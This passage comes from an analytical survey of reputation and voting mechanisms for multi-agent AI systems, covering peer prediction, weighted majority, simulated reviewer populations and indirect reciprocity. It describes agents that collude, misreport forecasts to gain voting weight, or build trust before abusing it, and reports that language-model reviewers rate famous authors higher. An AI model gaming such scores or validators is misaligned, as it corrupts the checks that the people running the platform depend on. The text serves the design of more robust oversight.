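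One response is to hide the votes until everyone has voted. In a commit-reveal scheme, each reviewer first submits a hash of their vote, and all the votes become visible together after the deadline. This stops reviewers from copying one another, but it doesn't change the calculation above, because the reviewer who keeps quiet there only has to guess how most people will vote.

Another reply is to reward dissenters who turn out to be right. The chance that the translation is faulty and the second reviewer misses the fault is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If later checks expose half of such faults, a bonus of 1.7 points is enough to make honest dissent worthwhile. If they expose one in ten, the bonus has to exceed eight points. Johnson's protocol credits vindicated dissenters and also lowers the scores of agents that approved an item which others later retract, so a smaller bonus might be enough. But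 this approach depends on how often later evidence shows who was right. In Prost's simulations of a scientific publishing network, the system rarely settled whether a criticism was right because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

Peer prediction, as Prost summarises it, scores each rating against the ratings of others so that honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The system converts each report into a forecast of what another reviewer will say, and scores that forecast.

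In the example, the report "faulty" becomes a forecast of 40% that the second reviewer will also report a fault, and the report "sound" becomes a forecast of 15%. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the second reviewer reports a fault and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who saw a fault expects a penalty of

0.4 × (1 − 0.40)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.40)² = 0.24

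for reporting it and 0.30 for hiding it. A reviewer who saw no fault expects 0.13 for saying so and 0.19 for inventing one. Honesty is the better choice in both cases, even though a reviewer who reports a fault will usually disagree with the next one.

This basic form needs an operator who knows how common faults are and how often reviewers notice them. It also has a second equilibrium, in which everybody always reports "sound". Each reviewer's penalty is then about 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 when everyone is honest, so reviewers who can coordinate do better by lying. Prost notes that peer prediction assumes raters don't collude.

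The same assumption underlies the Bayesian truth serum, a related method in which each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Raters earn rewards for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Johnson decided against such methods, partly because they rely on assumptions about agents' beliefs about one another that may not hold for language models with overlapping training data.

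### A simulation of hidden votes and weighted judges

In Johnson's protocol, when an agent objects to an item, reviewers may discuss it and then vote in secret, and each vote counts in proportion to the reviewer's reputation. A reviewer's reputation rises when its vote matches the final decision and falls when it doesn't.

Johnson tested a simplified version on 100 simulated agents of seven types. Honest agents vote according to an item's true quality. Lazy agents approve everything, sycophants copy the voter with the highest reputation, and broken agents fail intermittently. Malicious agents manipulate votes, strategic agents exploit the rules without breaking them, and adaptive agents build trust before abusing it. Under moderate adversity, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% were malicious; under stress, 25% were honest and 20% were malicious.

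Johnson ran every setting 30 times. Each run lasted 500 rounds and presented 1,000 items, half of them good by design, with five reviewers per item. The main measure was precision, the share of accepted items that were good.

| Setting | Moderate adversity | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Full protocol without reputation weighting | 0.794 | 0.738 |
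| Weighted votes, no discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One high-reputation agent decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Hidden voting added the most, 8.2 points under moderate adversity and 8.6 under stress. Reputation weighting added 3.2 and 6.9 points. Discussion made no significant difference, and handing every decision to one agent with a high reputation was much worse than a simple majority vote. No agent broke the rules often enough to trigger the protocol's formal sanctions, so the simulation did not test them.

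No language models took part. Johnson programmed some agents to copy the votes they could see, so the benefit of hiding votes depends on how much copying there would otherwise be. Johnson also modelled discussion only as an increase in the accuracy of the agents who joined it, so the result is weak evidence about real deliberation.

Johnson's central claim is that the protocol is resilient, because its precision fell by only 1.9 points under stress, while majority voting's fell by 5.1. Part of both declines seems to come from the items, not the reviewers. A system that accepts everything has a precision equal to the share of good items, and that share fell from 51% to 43%. If the other settings used the same mix of items, the full protocol let through about 22% of substandard items under moderate adversity and 18% under stress, and majority voting let through 27% and 24%. The protocol did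 better in both conditions, but neither method let through a larger share of substandard items as the population got worse.

Johnson also argues that honest agents will end up with higher scores than malicious ones, assuming that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. Decisions then usually reflect honest judgment, so honest agents match them more often and gain reputation, which gives them still more weight. Johnson concedes that this is circular, since it assumes the honest weighted majority the system is meant to produce, and offers it as an argument that an existing majority will last.

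Weighting agents' votes in proportion to how often they have matched the group's decisions strengthens whichever side starts with a majority. Suppose the whole group votes on every item, with equal weights at first, and half the items are good. Honest agents always judge correctly, and everyone else approves everything. If 60% of the agents are honest, every decision is correct. Honest agents match all the decisions and the others match half, so the honest share of the vote grows to 75%. If only 40% are honest, the group accepts everything. Honest agents then match half the decisions and the others match all of them, so the honest share shrinks to 25%.

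Reputation weighting helped in the stress setting, where only a quarter of the agents were honest, probably because the others didn't vote as a bloc. Lazy, broken and malicious agents go wrong in different ways, which can leave honest agents as the largest group that votes consistently. The result therefore doesn't show that the protocol would withstand a coordinated majority. Johnson also doesn't report final scores for each type of agent, so there is no direct test of the claim that honest agents end up with higher scores than the others.

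To allow for a consensus that is sometimes wrong, the simulation reversed 15% of the signals that told agents whether they had voted correctly. These random errors are fairly harmless because they don't change how agents rank against each other. An agent that always matches the consensus appears to match it 85% of the time, and one that matches it half the time still appears to match it half the time. But when real judges share a misconception, the consensus is wrong about the same sort of item every time, so the same well-informed dissenters repeatedly lose reputation.

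Johnson also replayed 202,315 real ratings of 1,670 Community Notes. The protocol agreed with the programme's final decisions on 98.9% of the notes, and a simple majority vote agreed on 99.1%. The protocol was 1.5 percentage points ahead on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (three notes out of 198) and 3.2 points behind on notes with more than 200. The replay used only notes on which raters had reached a verdict and treated that verdict as correct, so it can't show which method is better at finding the truth.

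### When a good name affects the verdict

If validators can see an agent's score, it can influence their verdict on the agent's next contribution. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) looked for this effect in over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers don't see the authors' names, but authors may post their papers publicly beforehand, and a reviewer can then find out who wrote them. The study compared papers posted before the review began with papers that stayed private until the decisions came out, and measured the authors' standing mainly by the rank of their institutions.

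Ratings rose with institutional standing whether or not a reviewer could identify a paper's authors, as one would expect if well-known institutions produce better papers. The rise was steeper when the reviewer could identify them. The extra effect was small, between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale across the whole range of institutions. It was statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues used the average standing of a paper's authors or that of the most prestigious author, but not when they used the first author's (p = 0.31). The effect of standing was largest near the borderline between acceptance and rejection, where a small shift can change the decision.

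Authors who post early also tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may differ in other ways, so Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as an upper bound, not a causal estimate.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with AI reviewers avoids that problem because it kept the paper fixed. Five language models rated the same 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author, from a less established researcher with few publications to a well-known senior one with over 100,000 citations. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was famous. The average gap is less certain, since they report it as 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appears to be the same standard set-up. The direction was the same for every prompt and every amount of text they tried.

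Even a modest effect of standing on ratings builds up when ratings feed back into standing. Suppose a smoothed score has an update weight of 0.1, and each extra point of standing adds 0.2 points to the next rating. A lucky start then takes about eight jobs to lose half its influence, instead of six or seven, and a real difference in quality eventually looks 25% larger than it is.

Reputation can also distort the record by changing how closely reviewers check the work. Johnson suggests that trusted contributors might face a shorter period for objections, and Chishti and colleagues would check agents more strictly after a violation. Both ideas save effort where problems seem unlikely. But suppose two translators each get 10% of their jobs wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of one's mistakes but only 30% of the more trusted one's. Their recorded failure rates would be 6% and 3%, so the trusted translator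 would seem to deserve the lighter checks. Hiding names from reviewers would keep reputation from biasing their judgments, and checking a random sample of everybody's work equally closely would reveal the bias from uneven checking.

### Several judges built on one model

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem. If the five judges are copies of one language model and make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is right 80% of the time, the same as one copy.

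Johnson argues that agents built on the same model are not independent judges, because their assessments are correlated draws from one distribution. Johnson did not test this, since the simulation contained no such judges. Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, having found that four models from two developers all favoured famous authors. Using judges from different developers may therefore not remove every shared bias.

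Even partly shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose all copies of a model get the same 10% of items wrong and err independently on the rest, so that each copy is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right 89% of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 90%.

Scoring these judges by their agreement with the majority makes the problem worse. In a large panel of such copies, the majority is wrong on the shared 10% of items and right on nearly everything else, and each copy agrees with it on about 90% of items. An error-free judge built on another model also agrees with the majority on about 90%, because it dissents only on the items the panel gets wrong. A copy that is right 80% of the time would therefore have the same reputation score as a judge that is always right.

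Johnson's protocol lets any established agent review an item, in the hope of attracting a variety of models. It doesn't require that variety, which Johnson lists as an open problem. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random and having others check their work independently. This makes collusion harder but doesn't help if all the verifiers tend to miss the same errors.

An operator can score judges without relying on the panel by mixing in items whose correct verdict is already known and scoring the judges on those. The flawless judge would then score 100% and the copies 80%. The judges must not be able to recognise the test items, and these must include the kind of item that the panel gets wrong. Known answers may not exist for questions of taste or for research that nobody can yet confirm.

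## How scores direct work and votes to some agents

A score can determine who gets the next job, how much it pays, whose votes count most and who may take on roles such as reviewing. These uses can improve results by giving more work and influence to better agents, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

### What a score buys

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy in which AI agents with different human owners compete for tasks. Each agent bids a price, and the system ranks the bids by

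0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

where fit is how well the agent's abilities match the task. Reputation starts at 0.5 and follows a smoothing rule. It also affects pay, because the system multiplies the winner's price by a factor that rises from 0.75 for the lowest reputation to 1.25 for the highest. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a perfect fit asks for 80 out of a budget of 100. Its bid has a value of 0.62, and if it wins it receives 96 before fees.

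The owner benefits from these earnings but also puts up a stake and loses part of it if the agent misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang expect owners to respond by preventing misbehaviour, so the system would discipline agents as well as sort them. An early version of the paper lists 23 hypotheses for the main experiment but reports results only from a small pilot.

In AgentCity, each agent has one vote on how to divide up the work, whatever its reputation. Johnson's protocol instead weights votes by reputation, and Community Notes makes contributors earn the right to write notes. Reputation can also affect whether other agents listen. In the system described in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps its own estimates of how reliable its peers are and cuts off those it considers malicious.

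*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that a client can assign a mathematical proof to an agent it doesn't trust, because the result is easy to check. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. A good score therefore matters most for work that is hard to validate, which is also where an accurate score is hardest to obtain.

### Turning mistakes into voting weight

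*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) shows how a system can combine the advice of many agents without knowing in advance which are good.

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. Ask each agent a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.
3. Add up the weights behind each answer and go with the heavier side.
4. Once the outcome is clear, multiply the weight of every agent that was wrong by a fixed number below 1, such as one half. Then return to step 2.

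Suppose each error halves an agent's weight, and one agent is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Over 20 rounds, they can expect to make 2 and 8 errors. If they make exactly that many, their weights fall from 1 to 1/4 and 1/256. The better agent then has 64 times the other's weight and 98.5% of the total, although its success rate is only one and a half times as high. The gap is this large because each additional error by the weaker agent doubles the ratio of their weights. After 40 rounds with the expected errors, the ratio is 4,096.

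If a client picks an agent at random in proportion to the weights, the advice is right 75% of the time at the start and 89.5% of the time after 20 rounds, even though neither agent has improved. The weights also depend on luck. In a typical run, the better agent makes three to nine fewer errors than the other, so its weight may be 8 to 512 times as large. In about one run in 60, the worse agent ends up with at least as much weight as the better one.

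The algorithm comes with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the agents are and whatever pattern their errors follow. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives a short proof for the version that halves weights. Whenever the vote goes wrong, agents with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If there are n agents, the total after M wrong votes is at most n × (3/4)^M. The best agent, with m errors, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and this can't exceed the total. It follows that

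M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

With 16 agents, the best of which makes 10 errors, the vote is wrong at most 33 times. If the system instead follows one agent, picked at random in proportion to the weights, the worst case improves to fewer than 20 expected errors.

The guarantee is only relative to the best agent in the system, so a system of 16 bad agents will still give bad advice. It also depends on correct verdicts in step 4, which a panel can't provide when its members make the same mistakes.

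### The likeness to evolution

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of how strategies spread through a population. In the form given in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016), the share of the population that uses a strategy changes at the rate

share × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff)

Strategies that earn more than average grow, and the others shrink. Under the Weighted Majority algorithm, an agent's share of the total weight grows in much the same way when it makes fewer errors than average. If two agents each start with half the weight and only one errs, its share falls to one third and the other's rises to two thirds.

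The Weighted Majority algorithm belongs to a family of methods called multiplicative weights. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) derives a standard member of this family by running replicator dynamics in discrete steps instead of continuous time. According to *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015), asexual evolution, in which each offspring is an exact copy of one parent, is the same as multiplicative weights run by a single player.

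Weighting agents by reputation is mathematically similar to selection in a population. However, unsuccessful strategies in a population become rare because their users die, leave or switch, whereas an agent with a tiny weight behaves exactly as before, and no agent has to copy the one with the highest weight.

The two processes may also reward different things. A strategy spreads in a population because of what it earns, whereas a score's operator decides what the weights reward. In the donation game, refusing earns more than helping, so replicator dynamics would eliminate helpers. An operator could give helpers more voting weight, but they would still earn less unless that weight brought them something worth more than what they give up by helping.

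### Experts who want more influence

Agents that understand how the weights work may have reason to misstate their beliefs. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, studied experts who forecast the probability of events and want the largest possible share of the weight in the next round. The system can score each forecast with the squared penalty from the peer-prediction example. This is a proper loss, meaning an expert minimises its expected loss by reporting its true belief.

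But an expert's share of the weight also depends on the other experts' losses. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, one expert thinks an event has a 50% chance and all the others call it impossible. The system multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, where η sets how strongly a loss reduces a weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the event happens, all the other experts lose weight, so the lone expert can gain far more influence than if it doesn't happen. The lone expert therefore does best by reporting a probability higher than the 50% it believes. With 100 experts, equal starting weights and η = 0.5, its best report is about 66%.

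Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive with the Weighted-Score Update:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)]

The average weights each expert's loss by its share. Because the new shares add up to 1 without rescaling, an expert's expected share falls linearly as its expected loss rises, whatever the others report, so an honest forecast gives it the largest expected share. The formula is also a step-by-step version of replicator dynamics, with low loss in place of high payoff.

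The update works like a bet in which each expert stakes a fraction η of its influence and the system divides the pooled stakes according to accuracy. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) reports that, within a class of algorithms that update experts' shares of influence directly, only those equivalent to such a bet give experts a reason to be honest.

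The result assumes yes-or-no events, a proper loss between 0 and 1, and a system that receives every forecast and outcome. It also assumes that experts care only about their share in the next round, so it does not cover an expert who has taken a bribe to influence the decision. With a suitable η, the system's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best of K experts by at most 2√(T ln K). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 429, or 0.04 per round.

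Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of American football games from a public contest with 267 games per season. It performed almost exactly as well as standard multiplicative weights, so the rule designed to encourage honest forecasts lost little accuracy. Because both algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, the test can't show whether people would have misreported under the standard rule.

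Experts who look further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting under the Weighted-Score Update, though the gains were negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues examined. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents a method that makes honest reporting the best strategy for all later rounds too. For each past event, the system draws one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises linearly with its loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, and repeats all the draws before the next round.

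This requires an expert's beliefs about different events to be independent. The guarantee is also weaker. The bound on the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of experts, which is 10 for 100 experts, whereas under the Weighted-Score Update it grows with the square root of that number's logarithm, which is about 2. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no honest method for such experts can avoid this, but they haven't proved it.

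None of these rules rewards experts for helping one another. Under the Weighted-Score Update, an expert's share falls when another expert's forecast improves, so experts have a reason to keep useful information to themselves.

### A test with language-model agents

Dynamic Reputation Filtering, the framework in *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses reputation to choose which language-model agents should work on a task. Agents propose solutions and rate each other's, and the framework gives more weight to raters with better reputations. Each agent's reputation starts at 0.5. If the agent's combined rating reaches a threshold, its reputation rises by a tenth of the rating times the difference between 1 and its current reputation. If the rating falls short, its reputation drops by a tenth of the rating times its current reputation.

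In Lou and colleagues' formula, worse work brings a smaller drop in reputation, although they write that it brings a larger one. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a failing rating of 0.5 but only 0.005 for a failing rating of 0.1. The system chooses agents by combining reputation and cost with a bonus for those it has rarely used.

All the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with prompts that told each to perform at low, medium or high ability. The system chose three agents for programming problems and five for logic puzzles from a pool of 6, 12 or 18. The comparison included DyLAN, in which agents rate each other and weak ones drop out during a task, and Reflexion, in which agents produce, evaluate and revise an answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at each pool size.

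| System | Programming: 6, 12, 18 agents | Logic puzzles: 6, 12, 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Reputation Filtering | 84.3, 86.5, 92.9 | 64.6, 65.9, 70.5 |
| DyLAN | 80.2, 83.1, 88.3 | 62.5, 64.4, 66.2 |
| Reflexion | 74.2, 80.6, 86.5 | 53.1, 58.2, 60.3 |

Dynamic Reputation Filtering also had the lowest average cost. On programming with 18 agents, for example, it averaged 0.71, compared with 0.81 for DyLAN. However, these costs were random numbers that the experimenters assigned. In a separate run of 30 programming problems, the reputations of high-ability agents rose and those of low-ability agents fell.

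The experiment tested sorting and task success but not cooperation, because the prompts fixed each agent's ability and no agent could gain by exploiting the others. Low-ability agents also stood in for malicious ones, so the experiment could not separate bad intentions from poor skills. Lou and colleagues did not report a run of their system without reputation scores, so its lead over DyLAN, between 1.5 and 4.6 percentage points, may come partly from other parts of the design.

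### Early leaders, newcomers and easy tasks

In the Weighted Majority algorithm, every agent answers every question, so even an agent with very little weight keeps building a record. When jobs are allocated by score, an agent is judged only on the jobs it gets.

Suppose two translators each get 80% of their jobs right. Both start with a Beta score of 0.5, and every job goes to the one with the higher score. If the first translator succeeds at the first job, its score rises to 0.67, and it gets every job until its failures catch up with its successes. There is a three in four chance that they never do and the second translator never gets a job, and this chance would be the same if the second translator were right 99% of the time.

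Ruan and Zhang expect a similar process in AgentCity, where good work builds the reputation that wins more work. They consider this useful because it should lead agents to specialise, but it also makes it hard for newcomers to get started. An equally able newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 would have to ask for less than 20 to beat the agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asked for 80.

A system that only reduces weights can instead give newcomers too much influence. After 20 rounds in the earlier example, the better agent has a weight of 1/4, so a newcomer who joined with a weight of 1 would outvote the other two combined. The designer has to set a newcomer's weight relative to the other agents' current weights.

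Halving weights also penalises agents that take hard tasks, just as a fixed pass mark does. Suppose two equally skilled translators would each get 95% of menus and 80% of contracts right. If one translates 20 menus and the other 20 contracts, they can expect one error and four errors respectively. If each error halves an agent's weight, the menu translator ends up with eight times the contract translator's weight. If agents avoid contracts as a result, the platform will learn little about who is good at them.

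The football contest shows how hard it can be to compare agents that choose their own tasks. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–19 season, only 302 made a forecast for every game. Freeman and colleagues drew their experts from those 302, but a working platform can't ignore 98% of its participants.

### Caps, trial work and allowances for difficulty

AgentCity limits concentration with a measure based on the squares of the agents' shares of the work. Ruan and Zhang calculate that no agent could take more than about 63% of the tasks when at least 15 agents are competing. The limit is loose, because three agents could divide all the work equally and stay within it, however many others were waiting.

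A tighter cap protects better against a leader that gets worse or abuses its position, such as one that builds trust to exploit it. But it also makes less use of what the system has learned. In the two-agent example, capping the better agent at 60% of the weight would reduce the accuracy of randomly chosen advice from 89.5% to 78%.

Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version of their algorithm that sets a minimum weight, which helps when the best agent changes over time. Without the minimum, an agent with 20 more errors than the leader has about a millionth of the leader's weight. Even if that agent is now always right, the leader has to make another 20 errors before their weights are equal. If a minimum had kept the agent at a hundredth of the leader's weight, seven errors would be enough.

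Trial work gives newcomers a chance to build a record. Freeman and colleagues include a form of it in a version of their method for systems that receive only the forecast of the expert they follow. For a share of its choices, the system follows an expert picked at random. If a platform with 20 agents assigned 10% of its jobs at random, every agent would get at least one job in 200 on average. If the leader is right 90% of the time and the average agent 70%, the trials would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points.

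The system also has to correct for seeing some agents more often than others. Freeman and colleagues do this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that agent. The bound on the extra loss then grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of settings for this method can avoid that growth rate in the worst case.

Dynamic Reputation Filtering gives rarely used agents a bonus. After 30 selections in total, an agent chosen once gets a bonus about 2 points higher than an agent chosen 20 times. Reputation ranges only from 0 to 1, so the bonus outweighs it early on and nearly every agent gets a trial.

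Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily a client can check and undo the result. This suggests trying newcomers out on jobs such as drafting an email before letting them send one.

A platform can keep agents from raising their scores by avoiding hard tasks if it compares each outcome with the average success rate for that type of job. If translators succeed at 80% of contracts, a success adds 0.20 to the score and a failure subtracts 0.80. If they succeed at 95% of menus, a success adds 0.05 and a failure subtracts 0.95. On average, neither type of job changes the score of a translator of average skill, so that translator has no reason to avoid contracts.

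The Weighted-Score Update makes this adjustment automatically by subtracting the average loss on the same event, which works when everybody forecasts that event. When only one translator does each job, the platform has to estimate the difficulty from similar jobs, and agents may still be able to pick out the easy ones. If only the best translators accept contracts, the success rate will be high, contracts will look easier than they are, and the score will give too little credit for them. Assigning some contracts at random would give a fairer estimate of their difficulty.

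## When reputation makes cooperation the better strategy

A reputation score favours cooperation, rather than just sorting agents, only if agents that help end up better off than those that refuse. Evolutionary game theorists have worked out when this happens, mostly in the donation game.

### The basic condition

In a large population of discriminators, every agent has one chance per round to give help and one to receive it. A donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. Everybody has a good record, so everybody helps, and each agent earns b − c per round.

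A single defector now joins. It never pays c, and it receives b from the donors who don't know its record, so it earns b(1 − q) per round. The discriminators do better if

b − c > b(1 − q)

which simplifies to

q > c/b

When help gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the donor, cooperation is the better strategy only if donors know more than 20% of records. If they know half, a discriminator earns 4 per round and a defector earns 2.5. If they know only a tenth, the discriminator still earns 4 but the defector earns 4.5, so defection spreads.

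Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, derived this condition from a more detailed model. They noted that it resembles Hamilton's rule, under which evolution favours helping a relative if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

The condition says that established discriminators can keep a lone defector out, but not that they could take over a population of defectors. A lone discriminator among defectors helps those whose records it doesn't know and gets nothing back. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* imply that discriminators gain ground only if their share of the population exceeds

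c(1 − q) / (q(b − c))

With b = 5 and c = 1, that is 25% if donors know half of all records and about 6% if they know 80%.

This sketch ignores the fact that newcomers have no record, so a defector can collect help until somebody sees it refuse. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, where an agent is either a donor or a recipient in each round, discriminators can keep defectors out only if the average number of rounds also exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same payoffs, this minimum is 2.3 rounds if q is 50% and 9 if q is 25%, and it grows without limit as q falls towards 20%. They also found that whenever reputation can sustain cooperation, the discriminators most willing to help strangers do best.

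The sketch also assumes that checking records takes no effort. If checking lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per round, a discriminator earns 3.9 among other helpers, while an agent that helps everyone without checking earns 4. Discriminators then slowly disappear, even though the population needs them to keep defectors out.

A single q also doesn't show why a donor lacks information. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, treat acts that nobody observed separately from reputations that have faded. Finally, the sketch assumes that nobody makes mistakes, and this assumption causes the most trouble for the theory.

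### Image scoring

In Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring model, an agent's score rises by one point whenever it helps and falls by one whenever it refuses. Each agent's strategy is a number k, and the agent helps anyone whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to 5, so an agent with k = −5 helps everybody and one with k = 6 helps nobody. An agent with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

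Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 agents with random strategies. In each generation, 125 donors met 125 recipients at random, so each agent took part in 2.5 encounters on average. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by a tenth of what the recipient gained. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In the run they describe, every agent had k = 0 after 166 generations.

When a few offspring switched to a random strategy, the population never settled. As in the earlier tournaments, unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators, which allowed defectors to return.

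Only discriminators who know a defector's record refuse to help it. If discriminators make up a share x of the population and agents interact for many rounds, the population can therefore resist defectors only while

x × q > c/b

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, at least 40% of agents have to be discriminators. Nowak and Sigmund found that, in some situations, defectors can invade only if they try rarely enough. The likely reason is that unconditional helpers keep helping defectors while discriminators stop, so even a failed invasion increases the share of discriminators. Long gaps between invasions give that share time to drift below the threshold.

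When agents learn about each other by observing encounters, strategies that help newcomers can become less common as the population grows. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen agents saw each encounter. These strategies made up 90% of the population on average when there were 20 agents, 47% when there were 50 and 18% when there were 100. A platform that publishes every score avoids this problem.

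Publishing every score can also limit how much agents help. If agents only need a certain score to receive help, they have a reason to stop helping once they reach it. Nowak and Sigmund tried a version in which agents could stop once their own score was high enough. When everybody knew all the scores, agents using the most common strategy helped recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while their own score was below 1. A score above 0 brought no extra help, so they gained nothing by earning one. When only some agents saw each act, agents using the most common strategy kept helping until their own score reached 4, which gave them a reserve in case some of their good deeds went unseen.

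### The cost of refusing a cheat

A more basic flaw in image scoring is that an agent loses a point for refusing to help a known defector, just as it would for refusing anyone else. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that discriminators lower their own scores when they punish others this way.

The loss can be large enough to make punishment irrational. In a simpler version of the model, an agent's reputation depends only on its last act as a donor. Suppose a discriminator meets a defector when b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5. Refusing to help saves the discriminator 1. But the next discriminator that could help it has a 50% chance of knowing that it refused, so it loses an expected 2.5 by refusing and does better by helping the defector.

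In general, a helper gives up c and protects future help worth bq. Helping anyone is therefore worthwhile when q > c/b, and so is helping cheats. An image score thus selects for helping everybody, whether or not the help allows cheats to persist. Agents that care about their image scores will stop punishing cheats, and once enough of them have stopped, defection becomes worthwhile again.

Mistakes make this worse. In a population of discriminators who know every record but accidentally fail to give 2% of the help they intend, a donor has a good record after a round only if it met a recipient with a good record and made no mistake. The share of agents with good records therefore shrinks by 2% every round. It drops below one half after 35 rounds and keeps falling towards zero, although no agent means to cheat. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical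 studies confirmed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents make errors of this kind.

A translation platform would have the same flaw if it lowered a translator's score for every declined job. Translators who turned down a client known for not paying would lose standing, and those who wanted a high score would have to keep working for that client. Changing the update rule wouldn't solve this, because the validator has to take the context into account when judging each refusal.

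### Judging a refusal by who was refused

Game theorists responded with assessment rules based on both the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. Under a rule called simple standing, a donor gets a bad reputation only by refusing someone with a good one. A discriminator can therefore refuse a cheat without harming its own reputation, and keep the 1 it saves by not helping.

The rule also stops mistakes from spreading. An agent that accidentally fails to give help it intended to give gets a bad reputation, but others can refuse to help it without losing their own good standing. It regains its good reputation the next time it acts correctly. If agents accidentally fail to give 2% of the help they intend, about 98% of the population has a good reputation at any time.

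Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that could sustain cooperation. Each rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation based on whether the donor helped, the recipient's reputation and the donor's previous reputation. These three inputs have eight combinations, so there are 256 possible rules. An agent also needs a strategy for when to help, based on its own reputation and the recipient's, and there are 16 possible strategies.

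Eight of the resulting pairs, known as the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and resist invasion by defectors. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, and Takács and colleagues describe what the eight have in common. The table shows the donor's reputation after each act.

| Donor before | Recipient | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
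|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Depends on the rule | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Under all eight rules, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. A good donor can punish a bad recipient by refusing to help and still remain good. A bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping someone good. The rules differ in only three entries, which can be filled in eight ways. Under all eight strategies, agents help good recipients, and good agents refuse bad ones.

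The open entries determine how strict a rule is. Simple standing lets an agent help a cheat and keep its good reputation, while a rule called stern judging gives the helper a bad reputation because helping a cheat undermines the punishment. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) describes all the leading eight as fully cooperative, meaning that the cooperation rate approaches 100% if everybody adopts one of them.

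These rules need more information than image scoring does. An observer who sees a refusal has to know the recipient's reputation to tell whether the donor was punishing a cheat or was cheating itself. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (2011) models a case in which the donor and the observer may each lack this information.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everybody agrees on who is good and who is bad. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, each agent instead keeps its own list of the others' reputations. Agents who aren't involved in an encounter see it with probability q, and anyone who learns what the donor did has a small chance of misreading it.

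One misreading can set off a chain of disagreements. Suppose Anna misreads something Ben did and thinks he is bad, while everybody else thinks he is good. She refuses to help him, as the rule requires. The others see her refuse to help someone they think is good, and conclude that she is bad. Somebody who missed this still thinks she is good and helps her, and under a strict rule the others condemn that person too.

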